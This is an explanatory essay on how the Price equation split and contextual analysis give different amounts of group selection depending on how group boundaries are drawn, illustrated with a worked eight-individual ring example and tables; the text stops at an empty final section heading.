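# How estimates of group selection depend on where group boundaries are drawn

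## Selection, groups and the boundary question

Group selection is natural selection that works through differences between groups. Some groups of organisms leave more descendants than others because of who is in them, and the traits common in those groups spread. Biologists have argued since the early 1960s about how much of evolution happens this way. Much of the argument concerns facts about nature, such as how small groups are and how often animals move between them, but some of it concerns how to measure group selection. A biologist must first decide which individuals belong together, and two biologists who decide differently can calculate different amounts of group selection from the same animals and the same births.

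### Trait, fitness and covariance

In this literature, a trait is any property of an individual that takes a numerical value. It may be a feeding rate, or whether an animal gives alarm calls, coded as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. An individual's fitness is its number of offspring or, in theoretical work, usually its expected number. Papers usually write z for the trait and w for fitness, with a bar over the letter for the mean of the whole population.

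Selection changes a trait when trait and fitness go together, and covariance measures how far they do. To get it, multiply each individual's fitness by its trait, take the mean of those products, and subtract the product of the two means:

Cov(w, z) = mean of (w × z) − w̄ × z̄

The result is positive if individuals with high trait values tend to leave more offspring than the rest, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

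George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had moved into evolutionary theory in London, tied this quantity to evolutionary change in a short note in *Nature*. The argument of Price (1970) is brief if inheritance is perfect, meaning that every offspring has exactly its parent's trait value. A population of N parents leaves N × w̄ offspring. Each parent contributes w of them, all with its own value of z, so the mean trait among the offspring is the mean of (w × z) divided by w̄. Subtract the parents' mean, and the change is

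Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

This is the one-level Price equation. The full version has a second term for offspring that differ systematically from their parents. This term is zero when inheritance is perfect. When the trait is 0 or 1, its mean is the proportion of 1s, so the equation gives the change in that proportion. Frank sets out this case in *The Price equation program* (2018). The equation also applies outside genetics. Price's own example was a course that some students drop. If the chance of finishing varies with IQ, and no student's IQ changes during the course, the same formula gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who start and those who finish.

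Price also wrote the covariance as a slope times a variance. The slope is that of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait, and the variance is the mean squared distance of the trait from its average. The product equals the covariance exactly, however poorly the line fits. Gardner (2020) explains this in *Price's equation made clear* because other biologists had read the equation as assuming straight-line effects.

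The equation follows from definitions alone, so it cannot be false and yields no predictions. Van Veelen and colleagues have likened it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but defends the equation, arguing that someone learning football does need to know what winning is. On his account, the equation defines selection, and anyone who applies it has to specify the units under selection, the population they belong to (which he calls the arena), the character, and the measure of fitness. So even the one-level equation needs one boundary, the edge of the population. Leaving out half the animals may change both the covariance and the mean fitness. Dividing the population into groups would add a second boundary, but no term of the one-level equation depends on where that boundary is drawn.

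### Why biologists look for selection between groups

Biologists usually invoke group selection to explain altruism, which in biology means behaviour that lowers an organism's own expected number of offspring and raises that of others, whatever the organism intends. Samir Okasha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, gives the example of vervet monkeys' alarm calls. A call warns the other monkeys of a predator but draws the predator's attention to the caller. Vervets call even though selection within the troop should favour silence, since a monkey that never calls still hears the others' warnings without taking that risk.

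Darwin saw the same difficulty in humans. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he observed that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his character. He then offered an explanation based on selection between groups, suggesting that a tribe with many such men would defeat most other tribes. For much of the twentieth century, many ecologists went further and assumed that selection produces whatever is good for the species. V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the idea explicit in 1962, when he proposed that animals limit their own numbers to avoid exhausting their food.

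G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith attacked this tradition in the mid-1960s, and most biologists came to agree with them that selection between groups is weak. The main difficulty, which became known as "subversion from within", is that a single selfish mutant in a group of altruists receives their help without giving any, and so outbreeds them. Individuals also reproduce much faster than groups do, so selfishness can take over a group before the group's own success has much effect.

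The models of the early 1970s mostly supported pessimism about group selection. They described many groups fixed in space, with a few migrants moving between them, and groups that overexploited their resources went extinct. An altruistic trait could take over a group only if the group was small enough for chance to overcome selection against the trait, and if migration was rare enough to keep selfish newcomers out. Few populations seemed to meet these conditions.

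### Wilson's trait groups

David Sloan Wilson proposed different groups without disputing that conclusion about the earlier ones. *A theory of group selection* (Wilson 1975) starts from the deme, the local population within which individuals mix and mate, and defines trait groups as "populations enclosed in areas smaller than the boundaries of the deme". For example, butterflies range over whole fields, and their movements set the size of the deme. But much of the feeding and competition happens among caterpillars, which keep to one or a few plants and so interact in far smaller groups.

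In the model, individuals settle into trait groups, affect one another's fitness there, leave, reproduce, and settle again in new groups drawn from the whole deme. The groups have no descendants, since they dissolve before reproduction. *A Theory of Group Selection* (Wilson 1976), the dissertation that reprints the paper, illustrates the effect with two groups and a defensive behaviour such as a warning cry. Three-quarters of the first group and one-quarter of the second carry the trait. Within each group, predators are more likely to take carriers than non-carriers, so the carriers' share of the first group falls from 0.75 to 0.66. But the first group, which has more carriers, loses fewer members overall, and among the survivors of both groups combined the carriers' share rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the groups had stayed apart, the carriers would have dwindled in each, but mixing carries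 the overall gain into the next round.

Every group has N members, each of type A or type B. Each A changes its own fitness by f_d (d for donor) and that of every other member of its group by f_r (r for recipient). Within a group, each B receives f_r from every A, while each A receives f_r from every other A and f_d from itself. The A's therefore do better than the B's in their group only if f_d is greater than f_r, which is the traditional condition for individual selection.

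With several groups, A's and B's need not have the same company. Let D be the number of A's in the group of an average A, minus the number of A's in the group of an average B. (Wilson's own term is this one with the sign reversed.) The A's now spread through the deme if

f_d > f_r × (1 − D)

If all groups have the same composition, D is 0 and the condition is the same as the old one. If every group is all A or all B, D equals N and the condition becomes f_d > −(N − 1) × f_r, which holds exactly when the trait raises the group's total fitness. If individuals settle at random, D is 1 on average, because an A has as many A's among its companions as a B does and also counts itself. The right-hand side is then 0, so any trait that increases its bearer's own number of offspring will spread, even if it helps the neighbours more.

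A trait that reduces its bearer's absolute number of offspring can spread only if D exceeds 1. In Wilson's example, female insects settle at random and lay e eggs each. The larvae mix freely within the group, but the e larvae from each female are alike, so D rises to e. With ten eggs per batch, the trait can spread even if a larva gives up almost nine times the benefit it confers on each companion. Clustering of relatives is one source of such sorting, and Wilson counted kin selection, the spread of help directed at relatives who tend to carry the same gene, as part of his theory. He also conceded in the dissertation's conclusions that the model could explain only traits that kin selection could also explain.

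The random case started a dispute that bears directly on boundaries. In a version with pairs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an actor gains 10 units of fitness by its action and gives its partner 20. In a mixed pair, the actor therefore gets 10 and its partner 20. If half the population are actors and pairs form at random, actors average 20 and the others 10, so the action spreads. Wilson called this group selection, because the actor does worse than its partner in every mixed pair. His critics called it individual selection, because an individual does better by acting, whoever its partner is. Both sides predict the same numbers of offspring, so counting offspring cannot settle which comparison should be called "individual".

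Wilson's definition also left several things open. He recognised that some trait groups are discrete, like those of mosquitoes that breed in small vessels of water, and that others are continuous. In the continuous case, each plant or territorial animal is the centre of its own trait group and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. Because neighbours do not share all the same neighbours, there may be no way to divide the population into separate groups. The model covers only the discrete case; Wilson wrote that the results generalise, but did not show how. Even where the edges are sharp, an "area" does not fix a single group. A warning cry carries further than competition for one leaf, so the same animal could belong to a large group for one trait and a small one for another. In the algebra, f_r is the same for every other member of the group, and there is no effect on anyone outside.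 Real effects tend to fade with distance, so someone has to decide how strong an effect must be for an individual to count as a member. Wilson's own example of a caterpillar on "one or a few plants" leaves open whether the group's area is a single plant or a clump.

### Eight individuals in a ring

An invented population, small enough to check by hand, keeps these difficulties apart. Eight individuals stand in a ring, numbered in order, so that 8 stands next to 1. Four are helpers, with trait 1, and four are not, with trait 0. They interact only in the pairs (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and (7,8). Each starts from 2 offspring, loses 1 if it helps, and gains 2 if its partner helps:

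fitness = 2 − own trait + 2 × partner's trait

| Individual | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait (1 = helper) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partner | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Fitness | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The eight individuals leave 20 offspring, so mean fitness is 2.5. The mean trait is 0.5. Multiplying each individual's fitness by its trait value counts only the helpers' offspring, 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, so the mean product is 8 / 8 = 1. The covariance is therefore 1 − 2.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, and the change in the mean trait is −0.25 / 2.5 = −0.1. With perfect inheritance, helpers fall from 50% to 40% of the population, which matches a direct count of 8 helpers among the 20 offspring.

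Helping declines because helpers are no more likely than non-helpers to have a helper as a partner; two of the four in each group do. Both types therefore gain equally from their partners' help, but helping reduces a helper's own offspring by 1, so helpers average 2 offspring and non-helpers 3. In Wilson's terms, f_d is −1, f_r is 2 and D is 1, the average value under random settling.

Different pairings would have changed who affected whom, and therefore how many offspring were born to each type. If the helpers had all paired with helpers, each would have left 3 offspring and each non-helper 2. Mean fitness would still have been 2.5, but the covariance would have been +0.25, and helpers would have risen to 60%.

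Drawing circles around individuals on a diagram of the ring does not change any trait or birth. One observer might circle the four pairs that interact. Another, who knows only where the eight individuals stand, might circle 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7 and 8 with 1, or divide the ring into two blocks of four. Each of these is a partition, an assignment of every individual to exactly one group. Under all of them, the covariance stays at −0.25 and the share of helpers still falls to 40%. But biologists have two standard ways of splitting the covariance into a group part and an individual part, and both take the partition as given, so redrawing the circles can change the size of each part.

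## How the Price split changes with the boundaries

Price published the older of these two methods in 1972, in *Extension of covariance selection mathematics*. In 1975 W. D. Hamilton, whose 1960s papers founded kin selection theory, applied it to the evolution of altruism in groups. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, traces nearly all modern discussion of group selection to those two papers. For the ring of eight, the method divides a covariance of −0.25.

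### Deriving the split

Take any partition of a population. Write W for the mean fitness of an individual's group and Z for the mean trait of that group. Each individual's fitness is its group's mean plus its own deviation from that mean:

w = W + (w − W)

The covariance of a sum with z is the sum of the covariances, so

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, z) + Cov(w − W, z)

Both terms on the right simplify. In the first, all members of a group share the same W, so the mean of W × z over the group is W × Z. Replacing each individual's z with the group mean Z therefore does not change the term, which equals Cov(W, Z), the covariance of the group means.

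In the second term, the deviations w − W add up to zero in every group. The mean of (w − W) × z over the members of one group is the mean of w × z in that group minus W × Z, which is just the covariance of fitness and trait inside the group. Averaging over the whole population gives the average of these inside covariances. The result is the Price split:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average of Cov(w, z) inside groups

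The first term is the between part and the second is the within part. Both averages must weight each group by its size. For example, if the ring is divided into the pair (1,2) and the other six, the correct weights give a between part of +0.083 and a within part of −0.333, which add up to the correct total of −0.25. Weighting the two groups equally gives +0.111 and −0.222, which add up to −0.111 instead.

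Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, derives the split in this way, from individuals up to groups. Price started with groups and worked down to their members. He treated groups as the things under selection, each with a mean trait, and used the second term of his full equation, which covers differences between offspring and their parents, for the change in each group's mean. Selection among the members produces that change, although at the group level it looks like imperfect inheritance. Price also assumed that nobody migrates between groups, and Lehtonen points out that the upward derivation does not need this assumption.

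The downward version helps interpret the within part. By the one-level Price equation, the covariance inside a group equals the group's mean fitness times the change in its mean trait. For example, in the pair (3,4), one of the two parents is a helper but only one of the five offspring is, so the share of helpers falls by 0.3. The pair's mean fitness is 2.5, so the covariance inside it is 2.5 × (−0.3) = −0.75.

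Biologists usually call the between part group selection and the within part individual selection. But the derivation depends only on which individuals are in each group. Members don't have to live together, interact or have anything in common. Frank likewise notes that a group in this notation is only a label on some individuals and need have no spatial or biological meaning. Eight individuals can form groups in 4,140 ways, and the split holds exactly for every one.

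### Six partitions of the ring

Six of those 4,140 partitions are enough to show how far the two parts can move:

| Partition | Groups | Between part | Within part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | (1,2), (3,4), (5,6), (7,8) | +0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| Blocks of four | (1–4), (5–8) | +0.0625 | −0.3125 | −0.25 |
| Pairs shifted by one place | (2,3), (4,5), (6,7), (8,1) | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
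| Opposite pairs | (1,5), (2,6), (3,7), (4,8) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| One group | (1–8) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Singletons | each individual alone | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The true pairs are the ones whose members actually affect each other. Their means are easy to check against the table of the eight individuals:

| True pair | Mean trait Z | Mean fitness W | W × Z | Covariance inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
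| (1,2) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (3,4) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| (5,6) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (7,8) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.375 | −0.375 |

The between part is 1.375 − 0.5 × 2.5 = +0.125, and the within part is the mean of the last column, −0.375. On the usual reading, group selection favours helping because pairs with more helpers leave more offspring, while individual selection opposes it three times as strongly. Dividing each part by the mean fitness of 2.5 gives its effect on the share of helpers. The between part raises the share by 5 percentage points and the within part lowers it by 15, which gives the observed fall of 10.

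An observer who circles each individual with its other neighbour gets the following:

| Shifted pair | Mean trait Z | Mean fitness W | W × Z | Covariance inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (4,5) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (6,7) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (8,1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

The between part is now 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25. The within part is 0 because no pair contains both types. On the usual reading, group selection acts against helping and there is no individual selection.

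The sign reverses because every act of helping now crosses a boundary between circles. Individual 3 loses fitness inside the circle (2,3), but the benefit goes to 4 in the next circle. The circles of non-helpers look productive because 4 and 7 receive help from outside, and the circles of helpers look unproductive because 3 and 8 get nothing back from their partners, who are also outside their circles.

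The opposite pairs give a between part of zero for a different reason. Each pair contains one helper and one non-helper, so the mean trait is the same in all four pairs and can't covary with group fitness. Their within part is −0.25, the average of covariances of +0.25 inside (1,5) and (2,6) and −0.75 inside (3,7) and (4,8).

The last two rows are the extremes. A single group has only one mean, so all of the covariance is within the group. With singletons, each individual's value is its group's mean, so all of the covariance is between groups. The opposite pairs give the same two numbers as the single group, and the shifted pairs give the same two as the singletons, so nobody could infer the partition from the numbers.

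### Splitting and merging groups

Some of these partitions are nested. Halving the ring gives the blocks of four, halving the blocks gives the true pairs, and halving the pairs gives singletons. Each halving moves covariance from the within-group part to the between-group part, and the amount moved is the covariance between the means of the new groups inside the old ones.

The block (1–4), for example, has mean trait 0.75 and mean fitness 2.75. It divides into the pairs (1,2), with mean trait 1 and mean fitness 3, and (3,4), with mean trait 0.5 and mean fitness 2.5. The products of trait and fitness are 3 and 1.25, which average 2.125. Subtracting 0.75 × 2.75 gives a covariance of 0.0625 between the pair means. The other block gives the same figure. Dividing the blocks into pairs therefore moves 0.0625 from the within part to the between part, which rises from 0.0625 to 0.125.

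The transfer can also be negative. Cutting the true pairs into singletons transfers −0.375, so the between part drops from +0.125 to −0.25. Across the four partitions, the between part is 0, +0.0625, +0.125 and −0.25. Smaller groups therefore do not always mean more selection between groups, or even selection in the same direction. The variance of the group means, by contrast, cannot fall when groups are cut, because each cut adds a variance, which is never negative. Its values in the four partitions are 0, 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.25.

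In the first three partitions, the between part equals the variance of the groups' mean traits. These partitions all keep partners together, so all the help that members give stays in the group. A group's mean fitness is then 2 plus its mean trait, because each helper loses 1 unit of fitness and gives its partner 2. The covariance between mean fitness and mean trait therefore equals the variance of the mean trait, so the between part can't be negative. The same is true of any partition of this ring that keeps partners together. If a boundary separates partners, the between part can be positive or negative.

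Frank describes the procedure as recursive, because anyone can apply the split again to the groups inside a group and keep all the levels. For the ring, a three-level version is

−0.25 = 0.0625 (between blocks) + 0.0625 (between pairs inside blocks) − 0.375 (inside pairs)

Selection between pairs is 0.125 in the two-level analysis and 0.0625 in this one, although the pairs are identical. The other 0.0625 is now counted as selection between blocks. The estimate for one level therefore depends on which larger groups the biologist includes, as well as on the boundaries at that level.

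Hamilton observed that the split can also be applied one level down, with individuals as the groups and their genes as the members. The within-group part then covers events such as meiotic drive, in which one copy of a gene gets into more than half of the sperm or eggs.

True pairs and shifted pairs are not nested in each other, so an observer can get from one grouping to the other only by merging some groups and splitting others. Each merge or split may transfer a positive or negative amount between the terms of the Price split.

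### What random groups give

Random groups also produce a between-group part, and its expected size has a simple formula. Let C be the total covariance between fitness and the trait, and let N individuals be assigned at random to groups of n. If fitness and trait values are measured as deviations from their population means, one group's contribution to the between-group part is the sum of its members' fitness deviations times the sum of their trait deviations, divided by n².

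Multiplying out the two sums gives two kinds of product. There are n products of an individual's fitness with its own trait, and these average C. There are also n(n − 1) products of one member's fitness with another member's trait. The trait deviations of the whole population add up to zero, so those of the other N − 1 individuals add up to minus the individual's own. The second kind of product therefore averages −C/(N − 1). Putting them together:

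expected between part = [nC − n(n − 1)C/(N − 1)] / n² = C × (N − n) / (n(N − 1))

If the ring's members are grouped at random, the between-group part averages 3/7 of the total for pairs (about −0.107) and 1/7 for groups of four (about −0.036). In a very large population the fraction approaches 1/n, where n is the group size, so it is about half for random pairs and a tenth for random groups of ten. A nonzero between-group part is therefore no evidence that the groups matter.

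The formula gives an average, and individual draws scatter widely around it. The ring is small enough to list all 105 ways of arranging eight individuals in four pairs:

| Between part | Within part | Number of pairings |
|---|---|---|
| +0.125 | −0.375 | 2 |
| 0 | −0.25 | 40 |
| −0.125 | −0.125 | 36 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 25 |
| −0.375 | +0.125 | 2 |

The two pairings in the top row have the same split. One is the true pairs. The other keeps (1,2) and (5,6) but joins 3 with 7 and 4 with 8, who have no effect on each other. The bottom row includes the pairing (3,8), (4,7), (1,5) and (2,6). An observer who took these to be the true pairs would report that individual selection favours helping and group selection opposes it, the opposite of the result for the actual true pairs.

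Khan's *Innate social aptitudes of man* works through the algebra of Hamilton's 1975 paper of the same title. Hamilton used a different kind of randomness, taken from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, in which organisms scatter at maturity and form new groups of n at random. A fraction q of them are altruists and a fraction p are not. Each altruist gives up k units of fitness and adds K units to the joint fitness of the other n − 1 members of its group. In a large population the variance of the trait is pq, of which pq/n lies between groups and (n − 1)pq/n within them.

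Multiplying each variance by the matching slope of fitness on trait gives the two parts. Between groups the slope is K − k, the gain per head to a group of altruists over a group without any. Within a group it is −k − K/(n − 1), because an altruist pays the cost and is also the one member who gets no share of its own help. The parts are therefore

between: (K − k) × pq/n

within: −[(n − 1)k + K] × pq/n

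When the two parts are added, K cancels and leaves −kpq, so altruism declines, as it does under random settling in Wilson's model, even though the between-group part is positive whenever K exceeds k. For the ring, k = 1, K = 2, n = 2 and p = q = 0.5, so the formulas give +0.125 between groups, −0.375 within groups and −0.25 in total, the same as the figures for the true pairs. If altruists tend to settle together, and F is the correlation between the types of two random members of a group, altruism spreads when K/k > 1/F. With the ring's values of K and k, F would have to be above one half.

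The two calculations are easy to confuse because both contain the fraction 1/n. In Hamilton's model, organisms settle at random and then affect their companions, so the groups are real but their membership is random. The blindfold calculation draws random boundaries after the births have happened. For pairs in the ring, Hamilton's formula gives a between part of +0.125, while the blindfold calculation gives an average of −0.107. Lehtonen explains the 1/n by kinship. An individual's relatedness to its whole group includes its relatedness to itself, which is 1, so its average relatedness to a group of n unrelated members is 1/n. The between part can therefore be far from zero in small groups of unrelated individuals.

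A between part far from the blindfold average indicates that the partition is not random with respect to trait and fitness, but group selection is not the only possible cause, so subtracting the average does not isolate it. Lehtonen gives the example of good eyesight, which raises an individual's own fitness and does not affect the rest of its group. If some groups happen to contain more sharp-eyed members than others, those groups will have higher mean fitness and the between part will be positive, possibly far above the blindfold average. Yet eyesight would improve in the same way if there were no groups at all. Contextual analysis tries to remove such cases by regression.

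### Whether a biologist can simply know the groups

Lehtonen asks the reader to imagine a population with no group structure and a data set of everyone's trait and fitness. Anyone can sort these individuals into arbitrary groups and calculate a between-group part, which may well not be zero, although there are no groups for selection to act between. The calculation would not reveal the mistake. If the Price split is the only tool in use, the amount of group selection in the population is undefined until someone chooses a partition, and the arithmetic is equally valid for a different partition.

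An obvious objection is that a biologist will know which partition to use. Nobody who had watched the ring would group 2 with 3, and a zoologist who studies ants can readily tell where one colony ends. On this view, almost all of the 4,140 partitions are irrelevant in practice because no competent person would propose them.

The reply holds in a mathematical model because the modeller sets the group boundaries. Many models of social evolution place individuals on separate islands with occasional migrants between them, and Lehtonen notes that such a model comes with groups that suit the split. For a wild population, the reply depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false.

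The Price split assumes that a population has group boundaries, but some populations have none, however well a biologist knows them. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (Frank 2013) quotes at length the 1975 passages in which Hamilton preferred to speak of group selection "where groups are clearly in evidence". For other populations he recommended inclusive fitness, which adds an action's effects on other individuals' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, to its effect on the actor's own. His example was a population without groups in which individuals move so little that their neighbours tend to be kin.

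The reply also depends on the assumption that fitness effects stop at the boundaries a biologist can see, such as the edges of nests, herds and plants, or gaps in space. Suppose the eight individuals were unevenly spaced, with 2 close to 3, 4 to 5, 6 to 7 and 8 to 1, while help still passed only within the true pairs. The visible clumps would then be the shifted pairs, so an accurate map of them would give the partition in which the between-group part has the wrong sign.

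One set of group boundaries won't suit every trait under study if the traits act over different distances. A warning cry, for example, affects more distant individuals than competition for a leaf does.

Even where all of this holds, the biologist is using knowledge that the split does not contain. The formula uses traits, offspring numbers and a list of each group's members, but not who helped whom. An experienced observer presumably has some criterion for membership but may never have stated it, and an equally experienced colleague might use a different one. If one of them circled the true pairs and the other the clumps, both would find that their two parts add up to −0.25, so that check can't be used to choose between the groupings.

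## How contextual analysis changes with the boundaries

The between-group part of the Price split includes both the benefits that group members get from their own traits and the benefits they get from each other's traits. In *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, Heisler and Damuth (1987) proposed separating the two by regression, which fits one equation to the data and estimates the effect of each variable with the others held constant. They called the method contextual analysis, after a technique from the social sciences.

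Heisler and Damuth started from a method that Lande and Arnold published in 1983 for distinguishing traits that affect fitness from traits that merely accompany them. Suppose that long-winged birds also tend to have long legs, but only wing length affects survival. Leg length will correlate with survival, but its coefficient should be close to zero in a regression on both lengths. Heisler and Damuth added properties of the group to the list of traits. The most common is the group-mean variable, which assigns each individual the mean trait value of its group.

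### The regression

Each individual has its own trait z and its group's mean trait Z. The equation is

w = a + b1·z + b2·Z + error

The constants a, b1 and b2 are the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. b1 is the expected difference in fitness between two individuals whose traits differ by one unit and whose groups have the same mean. b2 is the expected difference in fitness between two individuals who have the same trait and whose groups' means differ by one unit.

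To split the trait-fitness covariance, substitute the equation for w. The constant drops out, and least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with z, which leaves b1·Var(z) + b2·Cov(Z, z). Averaging z over a group gives Z, so Cov(Z, z) equals Var(Z), and

Cov(w, z) = b1·Var(z) + b2·Var(Z)

The first term is the individual contribution and the second is the group contribution. *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* (Okasha 2004) compares this result with the Price split and explains Heisler and Damuth's criterion that group selection requires b2 to differ from zero. The groups' means must also differ, since otherwise Var(Z) is zero.

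Z is constant inside a group, so b1 is the slope of fitness on the trait among group-mates, pooled over all groups. It equals the within-group part of the Price equation divided by the average trait variance inside groups. Across groups, the slope of mean fitness on mean trait is b1 + b2, which equals the between-group part divided by Var(Z). So b2 is the between-group slope minus the within-group slope. All these quantities depend on who belongs to which group, so contextual analysis requires a partition just as the Price split does.

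### The ring under different partitions

For the eight individuals in the ring, Var(z) is 0.25 and the total covariance is −0.25. Four of the partitions already described give these results:

| Partition | Var(Z) | b1 | b2 | Individual contribution | Group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.125 | −3 | 4 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Blocks of four | 0.0625 | −1.67 | 2.67 | −0.417 | +0.167 |
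| Shifted pairs | 0.25 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| Opposite pairs | 0 | −1 | no estimate | −0.25 | 0 for any b2 |

When the groups are the true pairs, contextual analysis gives a group contribution of +0.5, four times the between-group term in the Price equation. By this analysis, group selection raises the share of helpers by 20 percentage points and individual selection lowers it by 30.

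The blocks of four also keep partners together, but their group contribution is a third as large. The regression now relates an individual's fitness to the mean trait of four individuals, two of which don't affect that fitness. It gives each of the three helpers in the first block a fitted fitness of 2.33, although they have 3, 3 and 1 offspring.

The regression can't separate the effects of z and Z in the shifted pairs, because each pair contains two individuals of the same type and so z equals Z for everyone. The data fix only the sum b1 + b2, which is −1. They fit equally well with all the selection individual (b2 = 0) or all of it group selection (b1 = 0). Statistical software often drops one of two duplicate variables, and the answer then depends on which one it drops. Singletons cause the same problem. The two variables are rarely identical in real data, but the estimates become very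 imprecise if group-mates are very alike, as in clones.

With the opposite pairs, contextual analysis fails for a different reason. Z is 0.5 for everyone, so b2 can't be estimated. Because Var(Z) is zero, the group contribution is zero whatever the value of b2, so it is not evidence that group-mates have no effect on one another's fitness. Treating the whole ring as one group causes the same problem.

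Of the 105 ways to arrange the ring in pairs, 33 fail in one of these two ways. The other 72 give the following:

| Group contribution | Individual contribution | Number of pairings |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.75 | 2 |
| +0.25 | −0.5 | 16 |
| 0 | −0.25 | 36 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | 2 |

With random pairs, contextual analysis gives an average group contribution of exactly zero, whereas the Price split gives an average between part of −0.107. If the traits in each circle are fixed and chance decides only which helper or non-helper fills each place, a helper has an expected 2 offspring and a non-helper 3 in every circle, so on average the group mean explains nothing beyond the individual's own trait. Contextual analysis therefore removes the average error that random boundaries cause, at least for a trait with two values. In a population this small, though, half of the 72 pairings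 still give a nonzero group contribution.

A perfect fit does not identify the right partition or settle the sign of group selection. Every error is zero in the true pairs, but also in three other pairings. One of these joins 3 with 7 and 4 with 8, and gives the same contributions as the true pairs. The other two join 3 with 8 and 4 with 7, and pair 1 and 2 with 5 and 6. They give b1 = 1 and b2 = −4, so individual selection appears to favour helping and group selection to oppose it.

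### Whether an individual belongs to its own group

In the true pairs, b1 is −3, although helping reduces the helper's own offspring by only 1. This is because Z includes the individual's own trait. For the pair's mean to stay the same when an individual changes from non-helper to helper, its partner must change from helper to non-helper. The individual then loses 1 offspring by helping and the 2 it would have gained from its partner's help.

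Leaving the individual out of its own group avoids this. For pairs, the second variable is then the partner's trait p, and the equation is the fitness rule that defines the ring:

w = 2 − z + 2p

The individual contribution is now −1 × 0.25 = −0.25. The second contribution is the coefficient of p times Cov(z, p), and this covariance is zero because helpers are no more likely than non-helpers to have a helper as partner. The contributions have changed from −0.75 and +0.5 to −0.25 and 0, although the births and the circles are the same. A review of Okasha's 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* treats this "neighbour approach" as a separate version of the regression method.

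In groups of n, the group mean is 1/n of the individual's own trait plus (n − 1)/n of the mean trait of the others, so leaving the individual out of the group mean transfers b2·Var(z)/n from the group contribution to the individual contribution. The transfer is 0.5 for the true pairs and 0.167 for the blocks of four, and in both cases this is the whole group contribution. If the mean trait of the others has a coefficient of 2 and Var(z) is 0.25, the transfer drops to 0.056 in groups of ten, so whether the group mean includes the individual matters most in small groups.

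Which version makes more sense depends on how the trait works. A helper in the ring gets nothing from its own help, so its partner's trait is the natural variable. Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, describe bacterial colonies in which some cells release siderophores, molecules that collect iron. Making these molecules lowers the producers' fitness, but the whole colony shares them. A producer also benefits, so a mean that includes it describes what it receives. For a warning call that benefits only the others, the case for leaving the caller out is stronger.

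The results still depend on the boundaries when the individual is excluded. All 72 usable pairings of the ring now give contributions of −0.25 and 0, but only because the companion's trait is uncorrelated with the individual's own in each. The coefficient of the companion's trait still ranges from 2 in the true pairs to −2 in the pairings that reverse the sign. In a population where helpers tended to live with helpers, both contributions could change with the partition. Excluding the individual makes the failure worse for the opposite pairs, because each companion's trait is exactly 1 minus the individual's own, so neither coefficient can be estimated.

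### Traits that affect only their bearer

Contextual analysis has its clearest advantage with traits like good eyesight, where the between-group part of the Price split can be positive even though nobody interacts. Okasha uses a similar example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which an organism's fitness depends only on its own height. Okasha argues that most biologists would say there is no group selection here, because they could predict the outcome without knowing the groups.

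The ring illustrates this if 1 stands for tall, 0 for short, and fitness is 2 + z. The between part of the Price split is then +0.125 for the true pairs and +0.0625 for the blocks of four. The regression gives b1 = 1 and b2 = 0 for both, because fitness is an exact function of the individual's own trait and no other variable can improve the fit. The coefficients are the same for every partition in which the group means differ and at least one group contains both types. In the shifted pairs, z and Z coincide, so 2 + Z fits the births as well as 2 + z does, and the regression cannot rule out a group effect even though fitness depends only on the individual's own trait.

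Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, reports results for two theoretical models in which the groups are taken as given. Contextual analysis attributes all the selection to individuals when fitness depends only on an individual's own trait, and all of it to groups when fitness depends only on the group mean.

The argument for b2 = 0 requires fitness to be a straight-line function of the trait. A trait with only two values always meets this requirement, because a straight line can pass through any two points. A trait with three or more values may not. Take four individuals of sizes 0, 1, 2 and 2, who never interact and whose fitness is the square of their size: 0, 1, 4 and 4. The total covariance is 1.4375. Two observers pair them differently:

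| Pairs, by size | b1 | b2 | Individual contribution | Group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) and (2,2) | 1 | 1.33 | 0.6875 | +0.75 |
| (0,2) and (1,2) | 2.2 | −1.2 | 1.5125 | −0.075 |

In the first pairing, the only size difference within a pair is between 0 and 1. Going from 0 to 1 adds 1 to fitness, while going from 1 to 2 adds 3. The steeper increase occurs between pairs, so the regression attributes it to the group mean. The first observer would report that group selection favours large size and accounts for more than half of the total. The second would report weak group selection against large size, although individuals do not affect one another in either population.

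A biologist with a larger sample could add the square of the trait to the regression, which would bring b2 back to zero in this case, but this requires knowing or correctly guessing the shape of the curve. Unmeasured conditions can cause a similar error. If large plants grow mainly on rich soil and the groups are patches of ground, a patch's mean plant size also reflects its soil quality, so b2 may differ from zero even if no plant affects another.

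### Choosing between the two methods

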